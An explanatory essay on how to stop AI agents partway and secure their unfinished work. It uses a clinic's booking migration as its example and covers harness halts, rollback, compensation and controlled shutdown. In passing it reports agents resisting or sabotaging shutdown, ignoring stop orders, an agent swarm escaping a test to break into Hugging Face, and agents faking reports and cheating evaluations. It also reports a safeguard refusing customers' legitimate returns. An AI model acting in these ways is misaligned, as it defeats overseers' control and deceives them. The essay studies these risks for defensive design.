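A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If an agent stops partway through one, the database usually discards the whole group once the connection closes. Until then, the transaction may hold a lock that keeps other programs waiting. The clinic's lock, by contrast, is an ordinary setting that stays in place until someone changes it.

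Most irreversible effects arise when something leaves the systems that staff control. Staff can correct a text that gives a patient the wrong date by sending another, but they can't undo the disclosure if the agent sends a patient's test result to a stranger's phone.

An interrupted agent's effects also become harder to reverse the longer nobody acts. At eleven in the evening, a receptionist can cancel the switch-off in a minute. By one in the morning, staff have to restart the old system and work out what failed while it was off. If a patient then turns up for an appointment that no longer exists, the clinic can only apologise and offer another.

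Offsetting can also be incomplete. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Unwinding a completed trade is slow and costly, and it may not restore everything the investor had.

### Six places to halt a running agent

An agent's parts usually run on several machines that belong to different firms. The harness might run on a server that the clinic rents, while the model runs on its supplier's servers and the tools belong to other companies. Perez identifies at least six places where someone can halt a running agent, and halting it at any one of them leaves something untouched.

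| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | What the halt leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions already issued, which the harness may still carry out |
| The connections to tools | The organisation using the agent | Other tools and routes, which the harness may try instead |
| The server running the harness | The organisation using the agent, or its cloud provider | The model, and the possibility of starting the harness again elsewhere |
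| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The harness, with its tool calls already issued |
| The processors beneath the model | A chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, because export controls govern buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Every change already made elsewhere, while the cut may also corrupt the logs |

None of these halts would cancel the clinic's midnight switch-off, because the old booking system runs that job itself. Cutting the old system's power would only shut it down sooner.

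Revoking the agent's passwords can also make cleanup harder. If the manager does this before the cleanup is done, the agent can't lift the lock or cancel the job, so a member of staff with the right access has to do it. Leaving the passwords active lets the agent clean up, but also lets a runaway agent keep working.

The harness is probably the best place to start, because the model can act only through it. Perez points out that revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection works regardless of what the model outputs.

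### A stop button that did not stop the command

Even a halt at the harness can fail to stop work that the harness started. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested this on Crewroom, a harness Joshi built. The harness launched a 30-second command, and the tester pressed the interrupt keys four seconds later. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. The harness then exited with the code that normally means success. This happened in all three trials.

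The harness made no further requests to the model after the interruption, so by one reasonable definition the agent had stopped. But the record wrongly listed the command as "aborted", and that error could do more damage than the extra 26 seconds of work. If the command had been a payment, a person reading the record might well have paid again.

Timeouts had the same fault. A command with a three-second limit appeared in the record as timed out, but it kept running, finished its work and delayed the agent for 45 seconds. Joshi ran that test only once.

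Killing the harness worked better than pressing stop. In three trials the command died with it, and when the session resumed, the harness sent the model a message that the outcome was unknown and needed checking. But Joshi lists a case in which killing the harness just after it takes a lock, and before it is ready to handle an interruption, leaves both the lock and the running command behind. In 15 of 88 runs in a mode that handles one request and then exits, processes were still alive a second after the harness had closed. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted.

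One developer ran these tests on a private harness, and the stop and kill trials used scripted replies instead of a real model. The tests don't show how often other harnesses fail this way, and Joshi says that work on the faults is under way. The developer had written down the rule that a stop should hold everywhere and had a test for it, but the harness still broke the rule. A builder who had never considered the question would probably do no better.

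A harness can also keep running when requests to the model fail. When every request returned an overload error, Joshi's harness sent 18 requests over about 260 seconds before stopping. If a provider halts its model for a minute and then restores it, a harness like this could continue the task.

At least one user stopped agents fairly often. Logs from about three weeks of that person's use of Crewroom contain 320 completed turns and 40 that the person stopped, where a turn is the work done in response to one message. The counts are incomplete, but a harness that mishandles stops could have failed many times in that period.

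### Asking an agent to stop

Someone without access to the harness might try to stop an agent by sending it a message. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether this works. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini logged in to a server, checked its disk space, memory, workload and busiest programs, and wrote a summary. After an agent's first or second command, the experimenter sent a notice ordering it to halt and issue no further commands.

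In 20 trials the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server's owner could put it. In another 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation. No agent stopped in any of the 40 trials, and on average they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the task. The position of the notice affected only whether the agent's final message mentioned it, which happened in all 20 of the conversation trials and none of the command-output trials.

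The result depends on the model. With the same set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials, while GPT-4o-mini again never did. These models are all old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Still, an agent's reply acknowledging an order to stop is no evidence that it has stopped.

Munirathinam also changed a harness to end its loop as soon as it detected the notice. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials, across six models, compared with 23% when the model decided whether to stop. The result is unsurprising, since a model cannot act once its harness has quit. The trials used simulated tools, so they don't test whether a real command would have kept running, as it did in Joshi's harness.

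The experiment's measure of success would be too strict for the clinic. Munirathinam counted an agent as stopped only if it issued no further commands. The server check in the experiment changed nothing, so no agent had anything to tidy up. But at the clinic, an agent that used one last command to cancel the midnight switch-off would have failed this test. The proposed standard behind the notice allows for such a command, since it says an agent should complete the minimal step needed to leave a safe state.

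In other experiments, cited by Perez, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs. Those scenarios were artificial. In a different benchmark built from realistic, harmless situations, resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. For most interrupted agents today, unfinished work is probably a more common problem than resistance to shutdown.

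### Redirecting an agent over old work

When a user changes a request, the agent has to deal with its own half-finished work. In InterruptBench, the redirection test by Zou and colleagues, agents performed similarly when users corrected the request and when they added requirements. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 89 of the 165 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 completed 68 and Haiku 4.5 completed 61. Most models almost never succeeded without receiving the correction.

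Telling agents that a requirement had been withdrawn made less difference, because agents that weren't told often met the reduced request anyway. The message mainly helped agents finish sooner.

The researchers also sent up to three changes of mixed kinds in a row. Success rates were between 3% and 5% with no messages, and after three they ranged from 14% for Mistral Large 3 to 42% for Opus 4.5. Most models did better with each message because each one supplied information that the task required, so the improvement doesn't mean that interruptions help agents.

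Work an agent did before an interruption can make its final answer wrong. In one failed run, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving to a university, then added that the journey would start from a place called Randyland. The agent had already entered a different starting point. It acknowledged the new message but left the old address in the form, and reported times for the wrong route.

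In that example the agent left behind a form, which it could have corrected in seconds. But InterruptBench tests redirection, not clean-up, so an agent that placed two orders and cancelled neither could pass if the final request concerned only the second.

### Two cases in which the operator lost control

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

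OpenAI supplied the model and ran the test, so it presumably controlled several of the six places where someone could have halted the agents. That control did not help while OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing. The company they broke into had to end the intrusion, and for four days it could not ask the agents' operator what the agents had changed.

Establishing what had happened took much longer. The first public account, in July, described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Investigators' reports published on 26 August instead described hundreds of agents working together. The case also revealed a place to stop agents that is missing from Perez's list, the channel through which a group of them communicates. After one agent is stopped, the others still have whatever it told them.

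In the other case, the agent stopped too readily. A stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and gave the agent instructions. The agent deleted its files, handed over its administrative privileges and shut itself down. Perez uses the case to argue that a stop command needs reliable proof of who sent it. The case also shows that an agent's actions can have effects that outlast the run, since someone else now held the privileges and shutting down the agent would not have revoked them.

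### Leftovers with and without a building counterpart

Half-written records and locks are the closest equivalents of a half-built structure. Even if they stay as the agent left them, they can cause more trouble over time because people and other programs depend on them. While the clinic's old system stays locked, receptionists have to turn away each patient who calls. The similarity is stronger when an agent controls physical equipment. Perez imagines one that diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would leave the plants off, and they would take days to recover.

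Several other leftovers have ordinary counterparts on a building site:

- The agent's working passwords are like site keys that a departing contractor has not returned.
- The second agent, still phoning patients, is like a subcontractor that has not heard about the suspension.
- The 5,000 prepaid text messages are like steel that the contractor has ordered but not yet received.
- A log that records failed messages as delivered is like an inspection sheet that somebody filled in without looking.

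An interrupted AI agent can leave behind work that continues by itself. On an abandoned construction site, clay softens, steel rusts and fresh concrete hardens, but digging stops when the crew goes home. At the clinic, the next step in the agent's plan will run at midnight whether or not anyone is there. A long export that is already running will also continue, as will a second agent with its own harness and its own list of patients to call.

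Work can also restart after a deliberate stop. Some harnesses leave a marker while working so that they can resume the task after a crash. Joshi warns that if the marker survives a deliberate stop, the next restart will resume work that the user meant to end. Joshi didn't confirm this with a full test, but it is plausible, because the marker alone doesn't show whether the harness crashed or was stopped on purpose. A building site wouldn't restart without the owner noticing, because the contractor needs an instruction, a crew and usually a crane.

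Construction hazards are often visible, like the lean of the girder at Golden. The clinic's booking system is due to switch off, but that can't be seen from outside the building and may not be recorded in the agent's log. To find out what is still pending, staff have to check every system in which the agent had an account.

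## Bringing an agent's unfinished work to a safe state

Once staff have listed what an interrupted agent left behind, they can roll it back, compensate for it, finish it, or leave it in place and protect it. One job often needs several of these options, because staff can erase some effects completely and others not at all. The available options depend largely on what the harness recorded and saved before anyone stopped the agent.

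### Four routes

Rolling back means returning a system to a checkpoint, an earlier state that a person or program saved. If a coding agent has edited 30 files and a copy was saved before the first edit, restoring that copy removes all 30 edits, including any that nobody had noticed. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (Colombo and Pace, 2011) classes this as backward recovery, a return to an earlier, correct state. Rolling back requires a checkpoint that covers everything the agent changed, and it works badly if other people have used the system since the checkpoint. Restoring a booking database to its state at nine o'clock deletes the bookings that patients made at ten.

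Compensating means taking a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as cancelling a hotel booking. Because it deals with one action at a time, it doesn't affect other people's work. But a suitable counter-action has to exist and still be possible, and whoever takes it needs the details of the original action, such as the booking number. Both actions also leave traces, so the customer's card statement shows a charge and a refund, and perhaps a fee.

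Finishing forward means carrying out the remaining steps until the job reaches a consistent end. It makes sense when undoing the work would cause more trouble than completing it, and when the reason for the stop doesn't apply to the remaining steps. If nobody trusts the agent any more, a person or an ordinary program can do those steps.

Holding means leaving the work as it is and doing only what keeps it from causing harm. Staff cancel pending jobs, protect the affected records from further changes, check those records regularly and warn the people who use them. The contractor does much the same at a suspended basement pit. Holding is useful when nobody yet knows what went wrong, because rolling back or finishing might destroy evidence or repeat the mistake. It works only if staff can keep the unfinished work stable, and it takes their time for as long as it lasts.

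### The saga pattern

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, pointed out that long database transactions hold locks that delay shorter, more common ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a saga, so that other work can take place between the steps. The database system guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions amend the partial result.

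Suppose moving one appointment at the clinic takes three steps:

- T1 copies the appointment into the new system.
- T2 points the patient's online account to the new system.
- T3 deletes the appointment from the old system.

Each step has a compensation. C1 deletes the new copy, C2 points the account back, and C3 recreates the old appointment from the new copy. If someone cancels the move after all three steps, the full sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1. The compensations run in reverse because later steps depend on earlier ones. If C1 ran first, it would delete the only remaining copy of the appointment, and C3 could not recreate the old one.

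When the job is split, each step takes effect immediately, so a receptionist who looks between T1 and T3 sees the same appointment in both systems. A compensation can also fail, for example because the old system is down, so the program must be able to retry it safely.

*Rollback on Failures*, documentation from Restate, a company whose software helps long-running programs recover from failures, shows how an agent that books travel can undo its work. The program adds "cancel the hotel" to an undo list before it books the hotel, and if the trip falls through, it runs the list in reverse order. If it booked first, a crash between the two steps could leave a booking with no matching cancellation. But the list may then contain a cancellation for a booking that never went through, so Restate advises developers to make undo actions safe to repeat and safe to run when there is nothing to cancel.

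In some sagas, finishing becomes safer than undoing after a certain step, which Microsoft's guidance for software designers calls the pivot. Before the pivot, the program can still compensate for what it has done, but afterwards it has to complete all the remaining steps to reach a consistent result. Designers therefore make those steps safe to retry until they succeed. Microsoft's *Compensating transaction* recommends putting irreversible steps after all the critical checks. The clinic's agent did the opposite when it sent 150 texts before anyone had checked the new system.

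### Preparing for a stop

The harness should record each action before taking it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes each tool call to a permanent log as "pending", makes the call, and then marks it as completed or failed. If the harness stops during a payment, staff can see from the pending entry which payment to look up. If the harness wrote the entry only after the call, there could be no record of the payment. The log also needs to cover jobs that the agent schedules or passes to others.

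Checkpoints limit how much work a stop can spoil. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that works in short cycles of exploring, acting and checking. The harness keeps only results that pass the check, so the end of each cycle is a natural place to stop. On a benchmark of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the same model, though it took more than twice as many coding steps. The benchmark doesn't test whether the agent can undo effects outside its own workspace.

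Coding agents also offer checkpoints, but these may cover only part of what the agent can change. When Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in September 2025, users could restore their files, the conversation or both, but the feature tracked only changes made with the agent's editing tools. It did not restore a file that the agent had deleted by running a command, and restoring files on one computer does not undo changes to a database on another.

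Many programmers rely on Git, which records successive versions of a project's files. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared it with a system of their own. In 15 trials without any calls to a model, they scripted five mistakes an agent might make, rolled each one back and checked whether the task could continue. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could not continue in any trial, partly because these commands ignore files that Git isn't tracking. When the researchers added a command that deletes such files, the task could continue in 12 of the 15 trials. The other three failures came from a mistake that changed file permissions, which Git didn't fully restore.

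Cordon left no differences and passed all 15 checks. The rollback step alone took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Including the failed action and the check afterwards, the median was 179 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for the two simpler Git commands. The extra time hardly matters at this scale. It matters more that the common Git commands left the files in a state from which the task couldn't continue.

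Cordon's rollback is fast because it stages changes, preparing them without making them final. The agent edits a private copy of the files, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task against the user's request, the agent's permissions and a set of rules. It then either applies the changes and releases the messages, or discards everything. With a system like this, a manager who stopped the clinic's agent partway through could have cancelled all 150 texts.

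In a separate test, Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows that would lead an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking a password in a message. An unprotected agent took the harmful action in all 45, and Cordon blocked it every time. The team designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar risks. When risky steps required approval and received it, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

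Staging does not suit every task. An agent that needs a patient's answer before it can choose a new appointment can't leave its question in the outbox until the end. Cordon controls only the tools it can observe, and its rollback can't recall a sent message.

### Checking for a way back

A harness can also check before each action whether anyone could reverse it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hand-written list of tools and their possible undo actions, sorted into five tiers. The table applies these tiers to the clinic, with invented weights.

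| Tier | Clinic example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An exact reverse action exists | Locking the old system, which staff can unlock | 1.00 |
| Reversible while a condition holds | Scheduling the switch-off, which staff can cancel until midnight | 0.99, or 0 once the condition fails |
| Compensable with some loss | Buying 5,000 texts, with a refund less a 10% fee | 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855 |
| Uses something up for good | Deleting the only copy of a record | 0 |
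| Has an effect outside the system | Texting a patient | 0 |

The first factor in the third row is how confident the list's writer is in the entry. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80. The first three actions together score 0.855, so POLAR allows them, but adding one text lowers the score to zero.

The test ran six small and mid-sized models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. POLAR raised the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of the six models on the airline tasks, but at the shop it often refused returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to request. GPT-OSS-120B's average score on the shop tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

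Even the airline gains may have little to do with undo paths. A version that blocked nearly every change improved one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues also never ran the undo actions, so the scores for undo paths reflect what the list's writer believed. Until someone shows that those scores predict whether an undo will work, a low one is a better reason to ask a person than to refuse. A version of POLAR does ask the user, but its results could not be verified.

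### What to do when someone presses stop

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, sets out a "coordinated shutdown" for tests of AI systems, which applies equally well to an agent in ordinary use. It rests on the fact that stopping an agent can itself trigger further activity. A program might start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, and Lu's rule is to disable that task before stopping the agent. Lu proposes the design without reporting a trial of it. Together with the measures already described, it suggests the following order:

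1. Disable anything that the agent's silence would trigger. At the clinic, a monitoring program might restart the whole move from the beginning if it hears nothing from the agent for ten minutes.
2. Block new actions at the harness, so that the agent can't schedule more work while staff are cancelling the old.
3. Settle the actions in flight. Let each one finish or cancel it, then look in the system it was changing to see what happened.
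4. Cancel delegated and scheduled work, including anything that other agents have since started because of it.
5. Choose a route for each remaining effect, and undo or compensate in reverse order.
6. Release locks once the records behind them are consistent.
7. Revoke the agent's passwords and any that it passed on.
8. Have someone or something independent verify the result.
9. Report what staff undid, what they finished, what remains and what they still don't know.

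A step may need to happen earlier if a deadline is close. At five to midnight, for example, somebody should cancel the switch-off before doing anything else. If the agent is already causing harm, staff may not have time to look for silent triggers. A replacement program that keeps sending the expected signal would let them block the agent straight away. Lu recommends a trusted replacement for any service that has to keep running.

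Step 3 is easy to get wrong, because an interrupted action may have succeeded. After a crash, Cordon sends a half-executed job to a person for review, since the software can't determine how far the job got. It resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Staff can do the clean-up in steps 5 to 7 through a separate account that can only repair things, which lets them revoke the agent's passwords at the start. Alternatively, they can narrow the agent's permissions and let it do the clean-up. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists narrowing permissions as one of six ways to intervene in an agent's work, along with pausing it, referring it to a person, modifying an action, deferring an action, and rolling back an effect. With narrowed permissions, the clinic's agent could cancel the switch-off and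 lift the lock but do nothing else. That is reasonable if the manager stopped it for convenience, but a poor idea if it was misbehaving.

For step 8, Lu proposes an independent verifier that checks for running programs, pending tasks and access that still works. Neither the agent nor the software that carried out the shutdown should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. Joshi's harness recorded a command as aborted although the command ran to the end, so the verifier shouldn't rely on the harness's own records. Where danger is immediate, verification comes after the stop to avoid delaying it.

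The procedure depends heavily on good records. Lu notes that if the list of an agent's tasks is incomplete, staff may have to shut down unrelated work to be sure of stopping all of the agent's tasks. Shutdown also affects only activity still under the operator's control, so it may not reverse a change in another organisation's system.

### Automatic compensation

Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, automates most of step 5. When a tool fails, RAC retries if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool. If neither works, it uses its log to undo everything the agent did in the task, starting with the actions that depend on others. It finds the undo action for each tool in the developer's settings or the tool's description, and otherwise asks a model to suggest one. It then adds an account of what it did to the agent's working text. RAC responds to failures, so a harness would have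 to start the same routine when a person presses stop.

In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the researchers rigged the third booking to fail. To succeed, the agent had to cancel the first two. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three. The researchers attribute such declines to hallucination, in which the model makes things up. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but the failures illustrate that a fixed undo routine still depends on a model if a model picks the undo actions.

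RAC assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. The researchers chose this because many harmless tools, such as a command that prints a line on the screen, have no opposite, and raising an error for each one would get in the way of normal use. They acknowledge the problem with this assumption and suggest letting the user decide as a future improvement.

The assumption would be dangerous at the clinic. No tool can unsend a text, so RAC would treat the messages as if they had changed nothing and move the appointments back without telling the patients. POLAR instead blocks an action by default when it can't find a way to reverse it, which is why it refused ordinary returns at the shop. A developer can avoid both errors by labelling each tool in advance as harmless, undoable or irreversible, and having the harness ask a person about any tool without a label.

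### Four ways to settle the clinic's appointments

Suppose the manager stops the agent at three in the afternoon. Before moving any appointments, the agent saved copies of both booking systems and then locked the old one. It moved the appointments of 412 patients and texted 150 of them to use a new link for any changes. Six of the texts went to old phone numbers, so 144 patients received one. Since then, 20 patients have booked directly in the new system.

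Whichever route they take, staff cancel the switch-off immediately and stop the second agent from phoning patients. They also check the 20 new bookings, because some may be in slots that belong to other patients. The new system doesn't contain the 588 appointments still in the old one, so it shows those times as free.

To roll back, staff write down the 20 bookings, restore both systems from the saved copies and enter the 20 again in the old system. This also removes the lock and the half-written appointment that has no doctor. Restoring the old system loses nothing, because nobody could add a booking to it while the lock was on. If a scheduler outside the saved copy controls the switch-off, staff still have to cancel that separately. Restoring the databases can't undo the texts already sent to the 144 patients, which link to appointments that no longer exist. Those patients need a second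 text, which is a compensating action.

Without a saved copy, staff would have to compensate for everything. A script would recreate each of the 412 appointments in the old system in turn, latest first, check it and delete the new version. For the appointment without a doctor, someone would have to ask the patient or look through old emails. The 144 patients would get the same second text, and the clinic could ask for a refund on the remaining 4,706 prepaid messages. Any of the more than a thousand separate operations could go wrong, so the clinic would use this method only if it had no checkpoint.

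To finish forward, staff or a trusted program fill in the missing doctor, move the other 588 appointments, resend the six misdirected texts and notify the 850 patients who have heard nothing. Then they compare the two systems and, once the systems match, set a new date for the switch-off. No patient gets a contradictory message. This is the best route if the manager stopped the agent for a reason unrelated to the data, such as too many receptionists being off sick. If she stopped it because it was assigning patients to the wrong doctors, the 412 appointments already moved would first need correcting.

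Holding means staff keep both systems running, with 412 appointments in one and 588 in the other. The old system stays locked, and receptionists check both before offering a patient a time. The 144 patients can keep using their link. This works for a few days while the manager finds out what went wrong, but every phone call takes longer and every new booking could give two patients the same slot.

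The pivot can come at different points for different patients. Reversing the move would confuse the 144 who received a text, but most of the other 268 whose appointments moved would never notice. If the data are sound but the manager wants to postpone the rest of the move, she can keep the texted patients in the new system and decide about the others later. Splitting the list for more than a few days would bring back the risks of holding.

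### Before the agent starts again

Restarting an agent too early can undo the clean-up or repeat it. Someone should check the following before it takes another action:

- The cause of the stop no longer applies, and a person with authority over the job has approved the restart.
- Nothing from the earlier run is still active. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, documentation for the internet company's agent software, describes a built-in check that an agent has no unanswered tool calls, pending approvals or active turns. That check covers the agent itself, so someone also has to look for jobs scheduled on other machines and for markers that would resume the old task.
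- Staff know the outcome of every interrupted call. Cloudflare's software marks such calls as errors so that the model doesn't silently repeat them. A model that reads "error" might still repeat a payment, but that does no harm if the payment system accepts a unique reference for each payment and ignores duplicates.
- The agent's information is still current. Cloudflare suggests not continuing a turn automatically if the interruption happened more than a few minutes ago. At the clinic, receptionists may have changed dozens of appointments by hand, so the agent should read both lists again instead of relying on its notes.
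- Its saved instructions, memory and settings are fit to reuse, which Lu also requires. Leftovers from failed attempts do measurable harm. When Sun and colleagues let failed steps stay in their agent's files and memory, its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0 to 78.3.
- It has new passwords that cover only the remaining work.
- The state of the systems matches the report from the stop. This resembles the joint examination after a suspension under FIDIC, except that it has to finish before work resumes.

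Redirecting an agent requires the same checks on a smaller scale, because the old task has to end cleanly before the new one begins. In a design that Restate publishes for coding agents, a new message from the user cancels the running task and any tasks it has started. The new task starts only after the cancelled one has had a chance to clean up. The cancellation takes effect at the task's next recorded step, so an operation already under way may still finish. The clean-up includes only the steps the developer has programmed. If a user switches hotels, those steps have to include cancelling the first booking, and the user should see the cancellation fee before the agent books the second hotel.

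## Who should secure an agent's work after a stop

Whoever cleans up after a stopped agent must be able to find the unfinished work and have the access to deal with it. On a suspended building site this is normally the contractor, who keeps the site fenced and pumped out after the order to stop building. The equivalent at the clinic would be to give the agent a few more minutes and a short list of permitted actions.

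### The argument for borrowing the construction duty

The argument has three steps:

1. A half-finished state can be worse than never starting or finishing.
2. Whoever did the work often knows best what is loose.
3. An order to stop should therefore carry a limited permission, and a duty, to make the work safe.

The permission lets an agent cancel the midnight switch-off without disobeying the stop, and the duty makes it wrong for the agent to leave the switch-off in place.

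US workplace safety law already gives employers a version of the permission to secure their work after a stop. A federal court can halt an operation that puts workers in imminent danger, but it must let the employer shut down "in a safe and orderly manner", as Perez notes.

### Work that can simply freeze

Before the clinic's agent started, one system held all 1,000 appointments, and if the agent had finished, the other system would have held them all. Stopping it partway left a partial list in each, with the larger one in a system that is about to switch off.

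Many digital tasks don't become dangerous when left unfinished. An agent that is drafting a report or editing code in a private folder can stop at any step, and the half-finished file will be the same a year later. A general duty to make work safe after a stop would add unnecessary actions in these cases, and each one could go wrong. The experiments on interrupted agents described earlier did not measure how often a stop leaves something dangerous behind, so most stops may well be harmless.

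The duty to secure the work should therefore apply only if something will happen, or other people will stay blocked, unless somebody acts. A harness could check its log for running calls, locks, scheduled jobs and work passed to other agents. If it finds none, the agent can freeze.

Designers can also make more tasks safe to freeze partway. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect for certain actions. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or a program could keep deleted files recoverable for a while. The more of an agent's work can be delayed or undone in this way, the weaker the case for letting it act after a stop. Builders have fewer chances to do this, because work such as pouring concrete can't be made provisional.

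### Who knows what is loose

The clinic's agent scheduled the switch-off, and the manager who stops the agent may not know about it. People who take over half-secured work can make it worse without realising.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway had instructed. The air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

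This only partly supports the idea that whoever did the work should secure it. The firefighters removed part of what was holding the train, but the engineer had already secured it badly.

An agent can also give a false account of its own work. The clinic's log lists six misdirected texts as delivered, which is an honest mistake. Perez collects experiments with worse behaviour, including one in which AI agents in financial roles that faced dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when confronted. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it. Many of these tests used artificial situations, so they show that agents can mislead people about their work but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

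Agents may cut corners more often than they deceive. In the benchmark where models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time in realistic, harmless situations, they misbehaved to save effort 26% of the time. An agent that cuts corners might check only one system and then report that it had cancelled every pending job.

Knowledge of the unfinished work is also a weaker reason to have an agent secure it than to have a contractor do so. Much of what a site manager knows about a half-built basement is in the manager's head, but most of what an agent knows about its run is in the text that the harness sends to the model. The harness can give the same text to a person or a different model, so staff can often keep what the agent knew without keeping the agent involved. However, some harnesses shorten the text of long runs, and another copy of the same model may share the fault that led to the stop.

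Staff should treat the agent's own account as a list of leads to check. Lu points out that checking a specific safety condition can be much easier than doing the original task. A receptionist, for example, can see in seconds whether the midnight job still exists. But this check covers only the items on the list. If the agent leaves out the second agent that is phoning patients, everything it did list could still pass. Staff therefore need a list from another source, such as the harness's log and the accounts the agent could use.

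### When making safe becomes a pretext

An agent with permission to make its work safe could argue that splitting patients between two systems is dangerous, and then move the other 588. The argument is plausible, because finishing the job is sometimes the best way to reach a safe state. A contractor could use the same argument to justify building the basement slabs during a suspension.

The exception also makes disobedience harder to detect. A simple program can flag any action after an absolute stop as a breach, but if the agent may still take some actions, someone has to decide which ones are breaches.

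Some stop rules avoid this problem by fixing the end point in advance. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". Nobody had to judge a pilot's motives, because any later take-off would break the order. Similarly, when a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on a modern British train, the brakes don't apply automatically, so the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

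An agent's permission could work the same way, letting it cancel and report on things it had started but not create, send or buy anything. Moving appointment 413 would then clearly breach that permission.

The harness has to enforce these limits because models don't reliably follow written instructions. In shutdown experiments that Perez describes, Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions with higher priority. Most models became more likely to resist shutdown after the change.

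Tallam proposes stricter permissions, under which a person or agent can delegate only part of their authority and every permission expires. A permission to secure work would cover a small part of what the agent could already do and last a few minutes. Tallam's test software made each decision in a few microseconds, so speed should not be an obstacle. But Tallam has not tested the full system with live agents, and the software can only enforce the list of permitted actions that somebody gives it.

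### Cutting the power or stopping under control

Machine designers have long distinguished between two kinds of stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines a category 0 stop as "stopping by immediate removal of power". In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to a controlled halt before losing power. An emergency stop can be either kind, depending on the hazard. A heavy saw blade keeps spinning after it loses power, so braking it with the motor before cutting the power can stop it sooner.

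The equivalents for an agent are:

- **Immediate stop:** the harness refuses every further tool call from the agent, and a person or a separate program secures the work.
- **Controlled stop:** the harness allows only a short list of securing actions for a short time, and then refuses everything.

A chemical plant is an extreme example of a machine that needs a controlled stop. Cutting the power can release heat and pressure that the process was controlling, so trained operators follow a written shutdown sequence. Engineers also commonly design safety valves so that losing power or a signal moves the plant towards a safe state.

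The clinic could similarly let the lock on the old system expire after an hour unless someone renewed it, and require a person to confirm the switch-off at five to midnight. Then cutting the agent off would leave much less to secure.

These safeguards need protection too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that can edit the clean-up program or its own list of permitted actions could compromise its safeguards in a similar way.

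### Three reasons for stopping the clinic's agent

Suppose the manager has changed her mind and wants to keep the old booking system for another six months. Nothing suggests that the agent has made a mistake, so a controlled stop makes sense. The agent cancels the switch-off, calls off the second agent and lists what it has changed. If she also wants the 412 appointments moved back, she should give the agent new instructions, because that is a new task.

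Now suppose the manager meant to move only one doctor's patients but told the agent to move everyone. The agent can still cancel the old system's switch-off, because the clinic will need that system. But it shouldn't repair any records, because its idea of a correct record comes from the mistaken instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says a model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions. After a stop, a sensible version of this rule would allow only actions that are right on any plausible reading of the request.

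In the last case, the agent is misbehaving. The manager notices that it has been sending patients' test results to an outside address. She should order an immediate stop, have its passwords revoked, and have someone else secure all its work. An agent that secures its own work could destroy the evidence, as the financial agents did when they overwrote their data. Similarly, under construction contracts, a suspended contractor looks after the site, but one dismissed for default hands it over and leaves.

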